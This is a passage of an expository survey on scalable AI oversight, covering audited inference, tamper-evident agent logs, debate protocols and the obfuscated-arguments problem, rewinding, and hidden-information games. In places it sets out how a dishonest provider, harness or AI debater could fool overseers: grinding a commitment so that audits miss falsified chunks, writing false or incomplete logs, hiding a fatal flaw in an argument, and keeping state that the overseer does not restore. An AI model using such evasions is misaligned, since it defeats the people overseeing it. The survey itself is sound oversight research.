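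Lim and Yong's run with Llama-2-70B had 163 chunks. The company always has to prove the two at the ends, and the draw selected three of the other 161. A single false chunk among those 161 has a 3 in 161 chance (1.9%) of being sampled, so it would take 160 independent audits of the same fault to have a 95% chance of catching it. The commitment stops the company from changing chunks after the draw, but it doesn't improve these odds. Lim and Yong point out that they don't use an error-correcting code for the computation, so one false chunk doesn't cause errors in other chunks.

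They also tested using a fixed formula to derive the sample from the commitment. This saves a round of communication, but a dishonest company can falsify a value, see which chunks the formula selects, and try again until the selection misses the false ones. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds with the small model GPT-2. The random numbers therefore have to come from outside the company, for example from the auditor, and only after the company has registered a single commitment. If it could register many, it could later pick one whose sample misses the false chunks.

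Other systems use a similar order. *VeriLLM* (2025) draws the audit positions only after everyone has posted their commitments. In *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026), the company publishes the root of a hash tree over data about the model's internal activity before the verifier opens random positions. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the auditor poses as an ordinary user and reveals her role only after she has received the answer and the commitment, so the company can't behave honestly only when audited.

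For AI agent logs, a more serious problem is that the log may already be wrong when someone seals it. The software that runs an agent, often called the harness, usually also writes the log. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave a harness a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the previous one, and made the harness write false records in 28 runs. It left out a reply by the model in half of the runs and invented a sentence in the other half. The hash chain passed verification every time. They also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

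Logs can be incomplete even when nobody intends to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejects any reply that contains several tool calls, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. The logs of 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5 had gaps for this or one other reason. An overseer who samples entries from such a log can't see the missing ones, however many she reads.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a system that makes agent logs tamper-evident, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, shows why stronger tamper protection can't guarantee completeness. If an agent can take a forbidden action without changing any record that someone else writes, a history with the action and one without it can leave exactly the same evidence, so no reliable rule can confirm that the agent followed its policy. In Zhao's example, a signed log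 contains three emails and passes verification, but the company's mail gateway shows four.

The remedy is a second record that the agent and its harness don't control. Dai and colleagues recorded everything that passed between the harness and the model, then checked that record and the harness's log against each other. They fixed their rules before the runs with GPT-5.5, in which the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. This works better than sampling because a program can compare all the entries. The engineer with the billing log could compare it with the network's record of outgoing connections. If the agent sent the customer table to an outside server, the connection would appear there even if the log left it out.

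Such second records are not yet standard. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic logging, starting with a first group of uses in December 2027. Zhao notes that the article doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them.

### Why the theorem doesn't apply to ordinary arguments

In a probabilistically checkable debate, only the judge has a restricted view. Alice and Bob know the question and see every earlier move in full. After both have finished, random coin flips determine what stays hidden from the judge. This is a favourable case because neither debater can influence the selection and each can respond to everything the other has written.

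The construction also needs a judge whose decision rule is a known algorithm. In the last round, Alice proves what the judge would have decided after reading certain moves in full. She can prove this step by step if the rule is a formula with true and false values, but there are no such steps to write down if the judge is a person deciding whether an agent handled customer data properly. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* models human judgement as a black box that can answer a question but whose internal steps can't be examined. Alice can find out what the person thinks of an argument only by asking, which uses the attention that the protocol is meant to save.

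Nobody knows an encoding for ordinary language that makes a bad argument look bad almost everywhere. If the debaters encoded the text of their arguments, anyone who misquoted a sentence would have to change a large part of the codeword. But a single false premise in a 100-page argument would be encoded like any other sentence, and a judge who opened a few random bits of the codeword would learn nothing about it.

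A language model seems more promising as a judge because its computation is an algorithm, so Alice could in principle prove that the model would accept her argument. But producing such a proof is slow. In Lim and Yong's run, the proof for five of the 163 chunks took about 21 minutes, even though the model could process at most eight tokens of text. The proof would also establish only which verdict the model gives, so Alice could produce one for a misleading argument if it persuades the model. *Trust but Verify* (2026), which tests a protocol for language models inspired by interactive proofs, also concludes that the formal guarantees don't transfer.

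Some of the engineer's rules, such as a ban on connections to servers outside an approved list, are simple enough to check formally. But a program can quickly apply such a rule to all 5,000 steps, so she doesn't need a sample. The construction is most useful when a rule is formal and checking it takes far too much computation. This is common in complexity theory but not in reviews of an agent's work.

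A judge can also do without the code or the random sample if a debater shows her where to look. In a proof from *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice writes down the result of every gate in a circuit, and Bob names one gate whose result doesn't follow from its inputs. If the circuit has about a million gates, the judge reads 23 bits, made up of Bob's 20-bit answer and three of Alice's values. For any problem in PSPACE, the number of bits she must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

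This is more than the fixed number in the 1995 theorem, but that theorem didn't count the judge's reading of the question, whereas here every bit of it she reads counts. If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, she needs at least log n queries, and random choices could save her no more than about three. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that both debaters have unlimited computing power. They leave open whether real language models can argue this efficiently, and whether the result holds for a judge whose inner workings the debaters can't use.

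## Can an overseer judge a dispute by following only one branch of it?

In the circuit debate, the judge can read so little because Alice has written down the result of every gate and Bob knows which one is wrong. Many arguments are too long to write out in full, so the debaters can spell out only the part they disagree about, as in the prime-counting debate. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims, one debater picks a sub-claim, Alice splits that one in turn, and the judge decides only the small question at the end. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, call this debating a single "branch".

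If debaters split each claim into ten parts and do this for six levels, the full argument ends in a million small questions. If they follow only one branch, they write out just 60 sub-claims, and the judge answers one question. But if a single error makes the original claim false, the judge learns this only if the branch leads to that error.

### Two servers that disagree about a calculation

Finding the right branch is easiest when both sides have run the same calculation. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2013), in *Refereed delegation of computation*, consider a client who can't run a long program herself and gives it to several servers. If their answers differ, she acts as a referee. The protocol gives her the correct answer if at least one server is honest.

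Suppose two servers add up eight invoices of 40, 10, 25, 30, 15, 20, 5 and 35 euros. The first reports a total of 180 and the second 190. The referee asks for both subtotals after four invoices, and both are 105, so the disagreement starts later. After six invoices the subtotals are 140 and 150, and after five both are 120. The referee adds the sixth invoice, 20 euros, to 120 herself, gets 140, and rejects the second server's answer.

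For a real program, the servers would have to compare the entire contents of memory, so they send hashes instead. The hashes also commit the servers to what they sent. Canetti and colleagues built a prototype for Windows programs and ran it on commercial cloud servers. *Refereed Learning* (2025) describes such protocols as simpler and much more efficient than those for a single untrusted server.

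*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to neural network training. A referee finds the first training step where two companies' records differ, then the first operation in that step where they differ, such as a matrix multiplication, and recomputes only that operation. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The companies save their progress at intervals and rerun only the disputed stretch. With 20 saved points at each level, the reruns add up to less than 6% of the original training.

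The honest server can find where the other one went wrong by comparing their records. This works only if honest servers always get exactly the same result. Different chips add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding, so Arun and colleagues wrote software that makes them all use the same order. The software slowed a Llama model with a billion parameters by around 60%.

When two AI systems, Alice and Bob, argue about whether an agent handled customer data properly, they have no shared program whose steps they can compare. Alice decides how to split her claim, and Bob may have reached his opinion through completely different reasoning, so he has to find the flaw in her argument himself.

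### A flaw that neither debater can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) describe testing debates with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, which they call the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest example is about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers published as a factoring challenge. Fast tests show that it isn't prime, but they don't reveal its factors. A dishonest Alice can claim that it is prime and split that claim into two, that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these is false, but he has to guess which, because if he could always tell, he could factor the number. He has to guess again each time Alice splits a range.

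The judge can't rule against Alice whenever Bob says he suspects an error, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about an honest argument. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument that one debater vouches for and the other says contains an error somewhere. Any step she checks is always correct if the argument is honest, and almost always correct if it is dishonest.

Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example would cause trouble in practice, since an honest debater could explain that a primality test is much easier to check than a search for factors. But they were able to construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, including one about an iceberg and one about a train on a circular track. Their method is to choose a sub-claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong.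 The sub-claim must also be strong enough to support the answer and sound like something an honest debater would say. After repeating this many times, a dishonest debater has a collection of false claims to build on.

The honest arguments in these debates were also long. Two had around 30 sub-claims with less than half of the argument written out. To side with the honest debater on the final questions, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident. This evidence comes from people debating a small set of questions, so we can't infer from it how often trained models would use the same trick.

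The main difficulty is that finding the flaw takes more work than either debater can do, even though both can read every statement. The judge's restricted view is a smaller problem. Barnes and Christiano concluded that an overseer can trust an argument only if checking randomly chosen branches would reveal that it was wrong. This holds if the argument is small, or if it would take many errors to make its conclusion false. Later protocols rely on one of these two conditions.

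### Writing the argument out in full

Doubly-efficient debate, the protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues in which an honest debater needs only polynomial time, is for arguments short enough to write out. Everyone first agrees on a procedure for answering the question, which can be a list of instructions in ordinary language. In the simplest version, Alice follows the procedure and writes down every step, Bob names a step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest Bob can find an error by following the same procedure and comparing the results, as the servers do. Alice can't choose a confusing way to split up the argument because the procedure fixes the steps.

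This version uses cross-examination, which lets the participants question separate copies of each debater. Barnes and Christiano introduced it to stop debaters from making an ambiguous statement and choosing its meaning later. A copy doesn't know which part of the debate the others have moved on to, so it can't tailor its answer to that part. Without cross-examination, the debaters halve the computation repeatedly, as in the debate about a long simulation. The judge then has more to read, because each midpoint includes everything the procedure has in memory.

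In both versions, the number of human judgements stays the same however long the procedure is. The debaters do the rest of the work, and for some tasks it is more than they can do. For example, if Alice has written a large change to a program, she would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI system's own reasoning can be quite short even when the version a person could check is too long for the system to produce.

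The protocol also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this may overestimate their abilities. Suppose Bob reviews 5,000 steps, one of which is bad. If he recognises the bad step but mistakes 1% of the good ones for bad, he will think about 51 steps are bad and can name only one of them.

### An opponent who gives probabilities

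*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* relies on robustness instead. Alice, the prover, still splits the claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to say which of them is false. He only estimates how likely they are to be true, and Alice chooses the branch. After she has given her answer and Bob has estimated the probability of the original claim, each round works like this:

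1. Alice says whether Bob's estimate for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
2. Bob assigns a probability to every possible combination of true and false sub-claims.
3. A random draw from these probabilities settles which sub-claims count as true for the moment, and therefore whether the current claim does. Alice gains points if Bob's earlier estimate was wrong in the direction she named, and loses points if it was wrong in the other direction.
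4. Alice picks the sub-claim for the next round.

In the last round, a human judgement replaces the random draw.

Suppose Alice uses an obfuscated argument with ten sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. Bob can say that each has a 90% chance of being true and that exactly one is false. If Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points one time out of ten, so she gains nothing on average. In the older kind of debate, Bob would have to name the false sub-claim and would fail nine times out of ten.

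However, a dishonest Bob could give the same estimates when all ten sub-claims are true. He would then be completely wrong about the original claim but only 0.1 off on each sub-claim, so an honest Alice would gain very little by exposing him. The protocol therefore requires her argument to be stable, which means that if each sub-claim's answer has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion is wrong must be at most ρ times ε. For ten sub-claims that must all be true, ρ is 10. A smaller ρ makes it harder for Bob to hide a large error among many small ones.

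If Alice can split the claim in a stable way and knows the answers to all the sub-claims, her expected score is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels. The points at stake grow by a factor of ρ each round, so the round in which she catches Bob outweighs her earlier losses. For any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that limits her average score to 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small margin. This limit holds even if her argument is unstable. In that case she may lose although she is right, but Buhl and colleagues note that the overseer then gets no answer rather than a false one.

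An early version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version uses the separate probability of each sub-claim.

It is also unclear how to find the right Bob. In the proof, he starts with equal probabilities for all combinations and corrects them whenever Alice could distinguish his estimates from the truth. Nobody can run this method, because every correction requires knowing the truth, so it proves only that a suitable Bob of limited size exists. The bound on his size includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q sub-claims, which is about a billion for ten sub-claims and about 10^89 for 99, so each split can have only a few sub-claims.

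The Alignment Project, a fund for AI safety research, points out that most real computations depend on at least one unstable step. For example, the debaters may have to interpret a vague question first, and a wrong interpretation would invalidate everything that follows. The theorems treat such steps as known to everyone, including Bob, which isn't realistic for debates in ordinary language.

### Choosing the branch with weighted odds

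Li and colleagues also require robust arguments, but their protocol is simpler. Before the debate, everyone agrees on a limit ρ and on a rule for deciding whether a claim is true based on which of its sub-claims are true. For example, the rule might be that a claim is true if most of its sub-claims are.

1. Alice splits her claim into q sub-claims and says whether each is true or false. Under the rule, these answers have to support her claim, or she loses.
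2. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in the answers. If the result is above ρ, she loses.
3. Otherwise, the same calculation gives a probability for each sub-claim. Bob draws one at random with these probabilities, and Alice has to defend her answer to it in the next round.
4. After d rounds, a human judge answers the last question, and Alice wins if her answer is the same.

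Bob's measure of sensitivity is called fractional block sensitivity. A block is a set of sub-claims, and it is sensitive if reversing all of Alice's answers in it would reverse her conclusion. Bob gives each sub-claim i a weight t_i and solves a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve with standard methods:

- Minimise t_1 + t_2 + … + t_q.
- No weight may be negative.
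- In every sensitive block, the weights must add up to at least 1.

The smallest possible total is the sensitivity. He then draws each sub-claim with a probability of t_i divided by this total.

The same number also measures how well Alice can hide a lie. A second linear program gives each sensitive block B a weight w_B and maximizes the sum of these weights, with the constraint that the blocks containing any one sub-claim have a combined weight of at most 1. Its optimum always equals that of the first program. If Alice randomly chooses a block to answer wrongly, with probability proportional to its weight, any single answer is wrong with probability at most one divided by the sensitivity.

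Suppose Alice's claim is false, although her answers support it. Correcting all her false answers would reverse the conclusion, so the false answers form a sensitive block, and their weights add up to at least 1. The total of all weights is at most ρ, so Bob draws a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ, without needing to know which answers are false. Alice then has to defend a false claim in the next round, where the same reasoning applies. Over d rounds, the chance that Bob catches her is at least ρ^(-d).

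### Two thirds of 99 papers

In an example by Li and colleagues, an AI agent has written a social science paper, and one of its assumptions counts as justified if most of the published research supports it. Suppose there are 99 published papers and Alice says that 66 of them support the assumption. If most of the 99 don't support it, then at most 49 do, so at least 17 of Alice's 66 answers are false. The best weights are 1/17 for each of the 66 papers and zero for the rest, which add up to 66/17, or about 3.9. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, his chance of finding a false answer is at least the inverse of that sum, 17/66, or about 26%.

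The sensitivity depends heavily on the size of the majority that Alice claims:

| Rule and Alice's answers | False answers needed to reverse the conclusion | Sensitivity ρ | ρ^3, for three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, 99 of 99 papers in favour | 50 | 2.0 | 8 |
| Majority, 80 in favour | 31 | 2.6 | 17 |
| Majority, 66 in favour | 17 | 3.9 | 59 |
| Majority, 55 in favour | 6 | 9.2 | 770 |
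| Majority, 50 in favour | 1 | 50 | 125,000 |
| All 99 must be true, and Alice says they are | 1 | 99 | 970,299 |

For a large number of papers with two thirds in favour, ρ is 4. Suppose the claim about each paper rests on 99 smaller claims in the same way, and each of those on 99 more. The full argument then ends in 99^3, or 970,299, questions. With ρ = 4 and three levels, one run of the debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie. An honest Alice never loses a run, so a single loss is enough to reject her claim, and about 190 runs raise the chance of catching a lie to 95%. Human judges answer one question per run, or about 190 in total. Alice has to answer 297 sub-claims per run, or about 56,000 in total, which is still far fewer than 970,299.

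With a limit of 4, Alice would lose at once if she said only 55 papers were in favour, even if this were true. A limit of 10 would let her make that argument, but the debate would need about 3,000 runs.

The last row of the table applies to the engineer's billing log. The claim that the agent left customer data alone is true only if all 5,000 steps are harmless, so its sensitivity is 5,000 and Bob's method is only a random spot check. Repeatedly splitting the log in half doesn't help, because each split has a sensitivity of only 2, but reaching a single step takes 13 splits, and their sensitivities multiply to 2^13, or 8,192.

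Even with a large majority, the protocol depends on a person accepting Alice's way of splitting the claim. Li and colleagues assume the split is easy to check. If only 45 of the 99 papers were in favour, Alice could leave out 32 of the others and truthfully report that two thirds of the remaining 67 support her. The judge would have to notice that the list was incomplete, and the final question about a single paper wouldn't help her.

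The judge also has to recognise a bad paper when she sees one. The Alignment Project warns that an AI system could present many pieces of evidence that look independent but come from the same source. If 17 of the papers used the same faulty dataset and she didn't notice the fault in any of them, she would accept Alice's claim in every run.

### How much better could another protocol be?

Li and colleagues proved that no protocol of this kind can work with much less checking. They treat Bob and the judge as a single checker who can see Alice's complete tree of sub-claims and ask up to m questions about human judgements. If the claim is true and every split has sensitivity at least ρ, there is always a set of answers that would make the claim false if changed, and the chance that the checker asks for at least one of them is at most m/ρ^d. If the checker asks for none of them, the true and false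 cases look the same.

A checker who is right at least 95% of the time in both cases therefore needs at least 0.9 × ρ^d questions. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 58, so the 190 runs are about three times the minimum. The proof assumes that all the final questions are different. If they were all the same, asking once would be enough.

This result is consistent with doubly-efficient debate, whose judge could settle the same tree with one question, because the bound also counts Bob's questions. In doubly-efficient debate, the debaters would have to work through all 970,299 final questions before the judge answered one.

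The bound also assumes that human judgement is a black box. But training already gives a model a lot of information about which studies experts would consider flawed, and the model could use it to guess where Alice's errors are. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could use this information. They also mention that classical interactive proofs become much stronger when the code inside the black box is available, but they think it implausible that anyone could read the "code" behind a person's judgement.

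### What the guarantees mean for training

The guarantee for prover-estimator debate describes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader commits to a strategy and the other player then chooses the best response. Alice is the leader, so developers would have to train Bob to keep up with every change in her strategy. In the block-sensitivity protocol, Bob can use the same method against every Alice. Li and colleagues expect this to make training easier and more stable, but neither paper tests this by training models.

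They describe honesty in their protocol as a dominant strategy for both debaters. For Bob, the proof shows only that his method gives him a guaranteed chance against any Alice, which is slightly weaker. If he knew which paper was bad, he would do better by picking it than by drawing at random.

The two protocols also differ in what they guarantee for a single question. In prover-estimator debate, Alice's answers are correct with a probability of more than 1 − 5ε at equilibrium. If ε is 1%, more than 95% of her answers are correct, but the overseer doesn't know which ones are wrong. With ρ = 4 and three levels, the theorem also requires Alice's arguments to be stable on all but one in 25,600 questions, and requires her to know the answers to all the sub-claims on the same proportion of questions. The block-sensitivity protocol gives Bob his chance of 1 in 64 on every question that Alice answers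 falsely.

Since Bob only solves a linear program and makes a random draw, an ordinary computer program could play his part. The overseer then doesn't need a second AI system as capable as the first, or any assurance that the second is honest. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) contains a more general result. If the honest opponent in a debate needs only modest computing power, one can turn the debate into a protocol with a single AI system and the same guarantees.

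### Doing without the second debater

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) aim to remove the second debater. They object that debate needs two equally capable AI systems, one of which has to tell the truth. Their alternative works for ε-robust computations, meaning that the result stays the same if at most a fraction ε of the human judgements in the computation are wrong.

In their most efficient protocol for such computations, the AI system lists every question put to a person during the computation, along with its answer, and commits to the list with a hash tree. It then proves that, given these answers, the computation produces the claimed result. This proof covers only the part of the computation that follows known rules, so nobody has to describe human judgement as an algorithm. Finally, the overseer opens randomly chosen entries, their number proportional to 1/ε, and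 checks them with a person. If the claimed result is false, more than a fraction ε of the answers must be wrong, so the sample will probably include a wrong one.

With 66 of 99 papers in favour, at least 17 of the 99 answers must be wrong if the claim is false. A 95% chance of finding a wrong answer requires 16 random checks. Bob needs only 11, because he ignores the 33 papers that Alice already counts against herself. Li and colleagues describe the robustness condition as a special case of theirs in which every answer has the same weight. Otherwise, neither approach includes the other. The single AI system must carry out the entire computation, which has to be fixed in advance, whereas Alice can split her claim as she goes and never has to write out most of the tree.

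A single AI system can't replace debate for every computation. If the result depends on every human answer being right, the overseer would have to check all of them. Chen and colleagues avoid this when the answers follow a low-degree polynomial. The overseer then needs to check only one random point, because a wrong polynomial differs from the right one almost everywhere. They suggest this as a first step towards handling questions whose answers a simple machine learning model could learn, but human judgements are unlikely to fit a low-degree polynomial exactly.

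*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hash tree with rewinding, which requires the overseer to control the computer on which the AI system runs. The overseer saves the system's state once it has computed its list of answers, asks for one entry, restores the saved state, and asks for another. The system can't adapt its second answer to the first question because the restored state contains no record of that question. This has the same effect as fixing the list in advance, and the guarantee holds even against a system with unlimited computing power.

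Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on robust computations that consult a handwritten-digit classifier up to 67 million times. The classifier is similar to the judge in OpenAI's pixel debate. The overseer had to consult it a median of about 76 times, and had a less than one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a false result. But for computations with fewer than about seven million consultations, running the whole computation was faster than checking the proof. The protocol also becomes unsafe if the AI system can save information for its own later use in storage that the overseer doesn't restore.

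## What changes when the debaters cannot see everything either?

In most of the debates described so far, the judge can read very little, but Alice and Bob can each read everything the other has written. An overseer can't always arrange this. One debater may have access to a confidential customer file that the other isn't allowed to open, or Alice may have made a choice she hasn't told anyone about. An honest debater can then lose without making a mistake.

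The number-matching game shows why. This time, Alice writes down 0 or 1, and Bob wins if he writes the same number. If Bob can't see her number to copy it, he has no winning strategy, because whatever he writes, Alice may have written the other number. Alice has no winning strategy either, because Bob may guess right.

The best either of them can do is flip a coin. If either one does, Bob wins half of the games, whatever the other player does. The opponent can exploit any other plan. For example, if Alice writes 0 in 70% of the games, Bob can win 70% of them by always writing 0.

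The full-information theorem relies on one of the debaters having a winning strategy, which is always the case if the players see all earlier moves and the game has to end with a winner. One can find out which debater has it by working backwards from the final positions. At each position, the player to move can win if at least one move leads to a position that is already a win for that player. This method fails when Alice hides her number, because Bob would need to write 0 in one position and 1 in the other, but can't tell which position he is in.

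### A critic who has to guess

Suppose Alice fakes one of the N steps in a log, and Bob may name one step for the judge to open. If Bob can read the log and recognise the fake, he names it and wins. If he can't see the log, Alice can limit his chance of finding the fake to 1/N by choosing which step to fake at random. He can guarantee that chance by naming a step at random, so neither can do better. In the billing log, which has 5,000 steps, his chance is one in 5,000. The engineer's random check of fifty steps is fifty times as likely to find the fake.

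Even a small part of the evidence can help Bob a lot. If he sees only each step's command name, and just forty of the commands could have touched customer data, his chance rises to one in forty.

Bob's limited view also matters less if the claim would still hold despite a few errors. In the protocol by Li and colleagues, he has to see Alice's answers about the 99 papers, but his chance of drawing a false answer is the same even if he hasn't read any of the papers.

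### Working out who can win

Hidden moves also make it much harder to work out whether a player can be sure of winning. *The complexity of two-player games of incomplete information* (Reif, 1984) studies games in which parts of the position are private to one player. If ten bits describe a position, there are 1,024 possible positions. When both players see everything, a computer can work backwards through all of them. A player who sees only part of the position has to consider the set of positions that fit what he has seen, and there are 2^1024 possible sets, or about 10^308.

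The time needed to decide a game grows exponentially with the number of bits when both players see everything, and doubly exponentially when they don't. Reif proved that deciding games with hidden information is complete for doubly exponential time, so no algorithm can avoid this growth in the worst case.

With three players, no algorithm can decide every game of this kind, even if the position has a fixed size. Reif and Peterson (1981) cite their own earlier proof of this in *Decision Algorithms for Multiplayer Games of Incomplete Information*. In the proof, two witnesses play against an examiner. Each witness dictates the history of a computer program's run, one symbol at a time. The witnesses win if a history is correct and ends with the program accepting its input.

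The examiner can remember only a few symbols, but he can secretly let one witness get one step ahead in the program and then compare what the two dictate. A witness who doesn't know how far the other has got can't tell when it is safe to lie. The witnesses can therefore be sure of winning only if the program accepts, and no algorithm can determine this for every program.

Demaine and Hearn, in *Constraint Logic*, found a gap in this proof. If the players take turns in a fixed order, each witness knows how far the other has got, and the one who is behind can lie safely. They repaired the proof by having each witness dictate two copies of the history and having the examiner secretly choose which copy to continue. They also showed that one of the games in the original paper is decidable after all.

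The problem stays solvable if one can rank a team's members so that each sees everything the next one sees. Reif and Peterson call such games hierarchical. Suppose two critics work together against Alice. No such ranking exists if one can read only the agent's code and the other only the customer files, but one does exist if the first critic can read both. Even then, each additional group of players with its own view can make the problem exponentially harder, and *Lower bounds for multiplayer noncooperative games of incomplete information* (2001) proves that this increase is unavoidable in the worst case.

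However, the impossibility result applies only to games of unlimited length. A debate has a fixed number of turns, so a computer could in principle try every possible plan. Demaine and Hearn classify team games of limited length as complete for NEXP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a "yes" answer in exponential time, given a proof that may be exponentially long.

### When the judge controls what the players see

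These results are about whether a player can be sure of winning, but in the matching game no player can. Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995), in *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes*, therefore used mixed strategies to study which problems a polynomial-time judge can settle when the players lack information. With a mixed strategy, a player draws a complete plan at random before the game, from a distribution of their choice. The players send their moves only to the judge, who decides what to pass on.

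Feigenbaum later called mixed strategies "essential" to this model. They also require a different definition of success. In one version, Alice must be able to win with probability at least 2/3 if her claim is true, and Bob must be able to hold her to at most 1/3 if it is false. The problems that such a judge can settle depend on what the players see and remember:

| What the players know | Problems the judge can settle |
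|---|---|
| Both see all earlier moves | PSPACE |
| The judge may hide moves, both remember what they have seen, one round | PSPACE |
| The same, with polynomially many rounds | EXP |
| Alice may forget, Bob remembers | NEXP |
| Bob may forget, Alice remembers | coNEXP |

EXP contains the problems solvable in exponential time, and coNEXP is like NEXP, except that the proofs are for "no" answers. Feigenbaum reports that Feige and Kilian's *Making Games Short* (1997) proved the two results for players who remember everything.

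The judge gains from a player's poor memory because a player who can't remember the earlier questions has to answer each question the same way, whatever came before it. The player's answers then amount to a huge table that was complete before the game began. The judge can look up a few entries in this table, though she could never read it in full, and Alice can't adapt later answers to earlier questions. The rewinding protocol by Guan and colleagues has the same effect, because restoring the AI system's saved state makes it forget.

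When debaters have full information, the problems that debates can decide are those in PSPACE under many different rules, including those of probabilistically checkable debates. If some information is hidden, the class of problems depends on the number of rounds and on which debaters forget what they knew earlier. Feigenbaum observed in 1998 that no known complexity class matches a type of imperfect-information game as robustly as PSPACE matches games with full information.

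### When only Alice is in the dark

In the debates that Demirci, Say and Yakaryılmaz, in *The Complexity of Debate Checking*, analyse, Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob can hide some or all of his messages from her. Bob and the judge see everything. In a complete-information debate he hides nothing, in a partial-information debate he may hide some messages, and in a zero-information debate he has to hide them all. For a judge who makes no random choices, the results are:

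| Limit on the judge | Complete information | Partial information | Zero information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial time | PSPACE | PSPACE | Σ2 |
| Memory proportional to the logarithm of the question's length, no time limit | P | EXP | PSPACE |

Σ2 contains the problems that a two-step game can settle, such as the debate about the best holiday destination. If Alice hears nothing from Bob, she might as well give her whole speech first and let him reply afterwards. Her claim must then have the form "there is a speech that wins against every reply", however many turns the debate has.

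Similarly, if Alice has to match a number that Bob hides from her, she can be sure of winning only if "there is an x that equals every y," which is false.

Bob gains nothing from being allowed to hide some of his messages from Alice if the judge's only limit is time. Alice can't react to a hidden message, so Bob can save all of them for the end of the debate without changing who wins.

A judge with little memory can't wait until then. Suppose Alice reads out a list of 5,000 entries twice, and the judge has to check that the two readings match but can remember only one entry. Bob can tell the judge which entry to remember. If Alice overhears, she can repeat that entry correctly and change any other. If she doesn't, any entry she changes might be the one the judge remembers.

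However, Demirci and colleagues consider only players who make no random choices. Their definition requires that, for each of Alice's dishonest plans, some choice by Bob exposes it. If she plans to change entry 3,412, Bob has such a choice. But if she draws the entry at random just before the second reading, Bob can't know which one to pick, and his chance of exposing her is again one in 5,000. Feigenbaum notes that earlier attempts to classify imperfect-information games without mixed strategies were unsatisfactory. The results for partial and zero information also give an overseer less assurance than the names of the classes suggest.

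A recent improvement also depends on both debaters seeing everything. In *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error*, Gezer (2026) considers a judge with a fixed amount of memory and a fixed number of coin flips. To settle a question, the judge must follow a computation that reads several places in the input at once. Alice reports what is in each place, and the judge secretly picks only one to check. In the earlier protocol by Demirci and colleagues, a lie the judge missed could keep the debate going forever.

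Gezer's solution lets Bob give up a round as soon as he notices a false report. If the judge missed the lie, she starts again and secretly picks a new place. With four places, the judge catches a lie in at least a quarter of the rounds. A lying Alice wins only if the judge misses her lie in every round, so 17 rounds reduce her chance to below 1%. Bob can't hurt an honest Alice by giving up rounds without a reason, because she wins those rounds.

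Gezer describes an "information barrier" to using this method when Bob hides messages from Alice. Bob's hidden choices can change which places the computation reads, so only he knows what the correct reports are. Alice can't check the reports, and Bob won't point out his own lies if he is dishonest. Whether a different rule for giving up rounds would work remains an open question.

### Why a larger class doesn't make oversight easier

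In the model by Feigenbaum and colleagues, a judge seems to gain from hidden information, since EXP and NEXP both contain PSPACE. She hides messages only when this is useful and can always pass everything on. An engineer whose debaters may not open a customer file doesn't have that option. Her situation is more like a zero-information debate, where the rules require hidden messages and a polynomial-time judge can probably settle far fewer problems than with open ones.

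The players' strategies also become harder to find. Suppose Alice has to answer 20 yes-or-no challenges in a row. A complete plan lists an answer to each of about two million possible sequences of challenges. If all moves are visible, she doesn't need the full plan, because she can work out the best answer to each challenge as it comes. With hidden moves, the best answer in one situation can depend on what she would do in others. In poker, for example, a large bet with good cards wins less if the player never bluffs, because opponents who know this will fold.

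A game can be hard to solve even if each player makes only one hidden move. *On the complexity of succinct zero-sum games* reports that when players have a huge number of possible moves and a small circuit determines the payoff, calculating the game's exact value is at least as hard as any problem in EXP. Finding a nearly optimal strategy is easier, although the method still needs a way to solve NP problems. Such a strategy can be fairly simple. If each player writes a 100-bit message, a standard sampling argument shows that a player can get within five percentage points of the best possible chance of winning by choosing at random from a suitable list of about 14,000 messages.

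Training by self-play may not find the right mixture. If each player in the matching game learns the best reply to the opponent's latest move, Bob learns to write 0, Alice switches to 1, Bob follows, and Alice switches back. Over time, each may write 0 about half the time, but both are predictable at any given moment.

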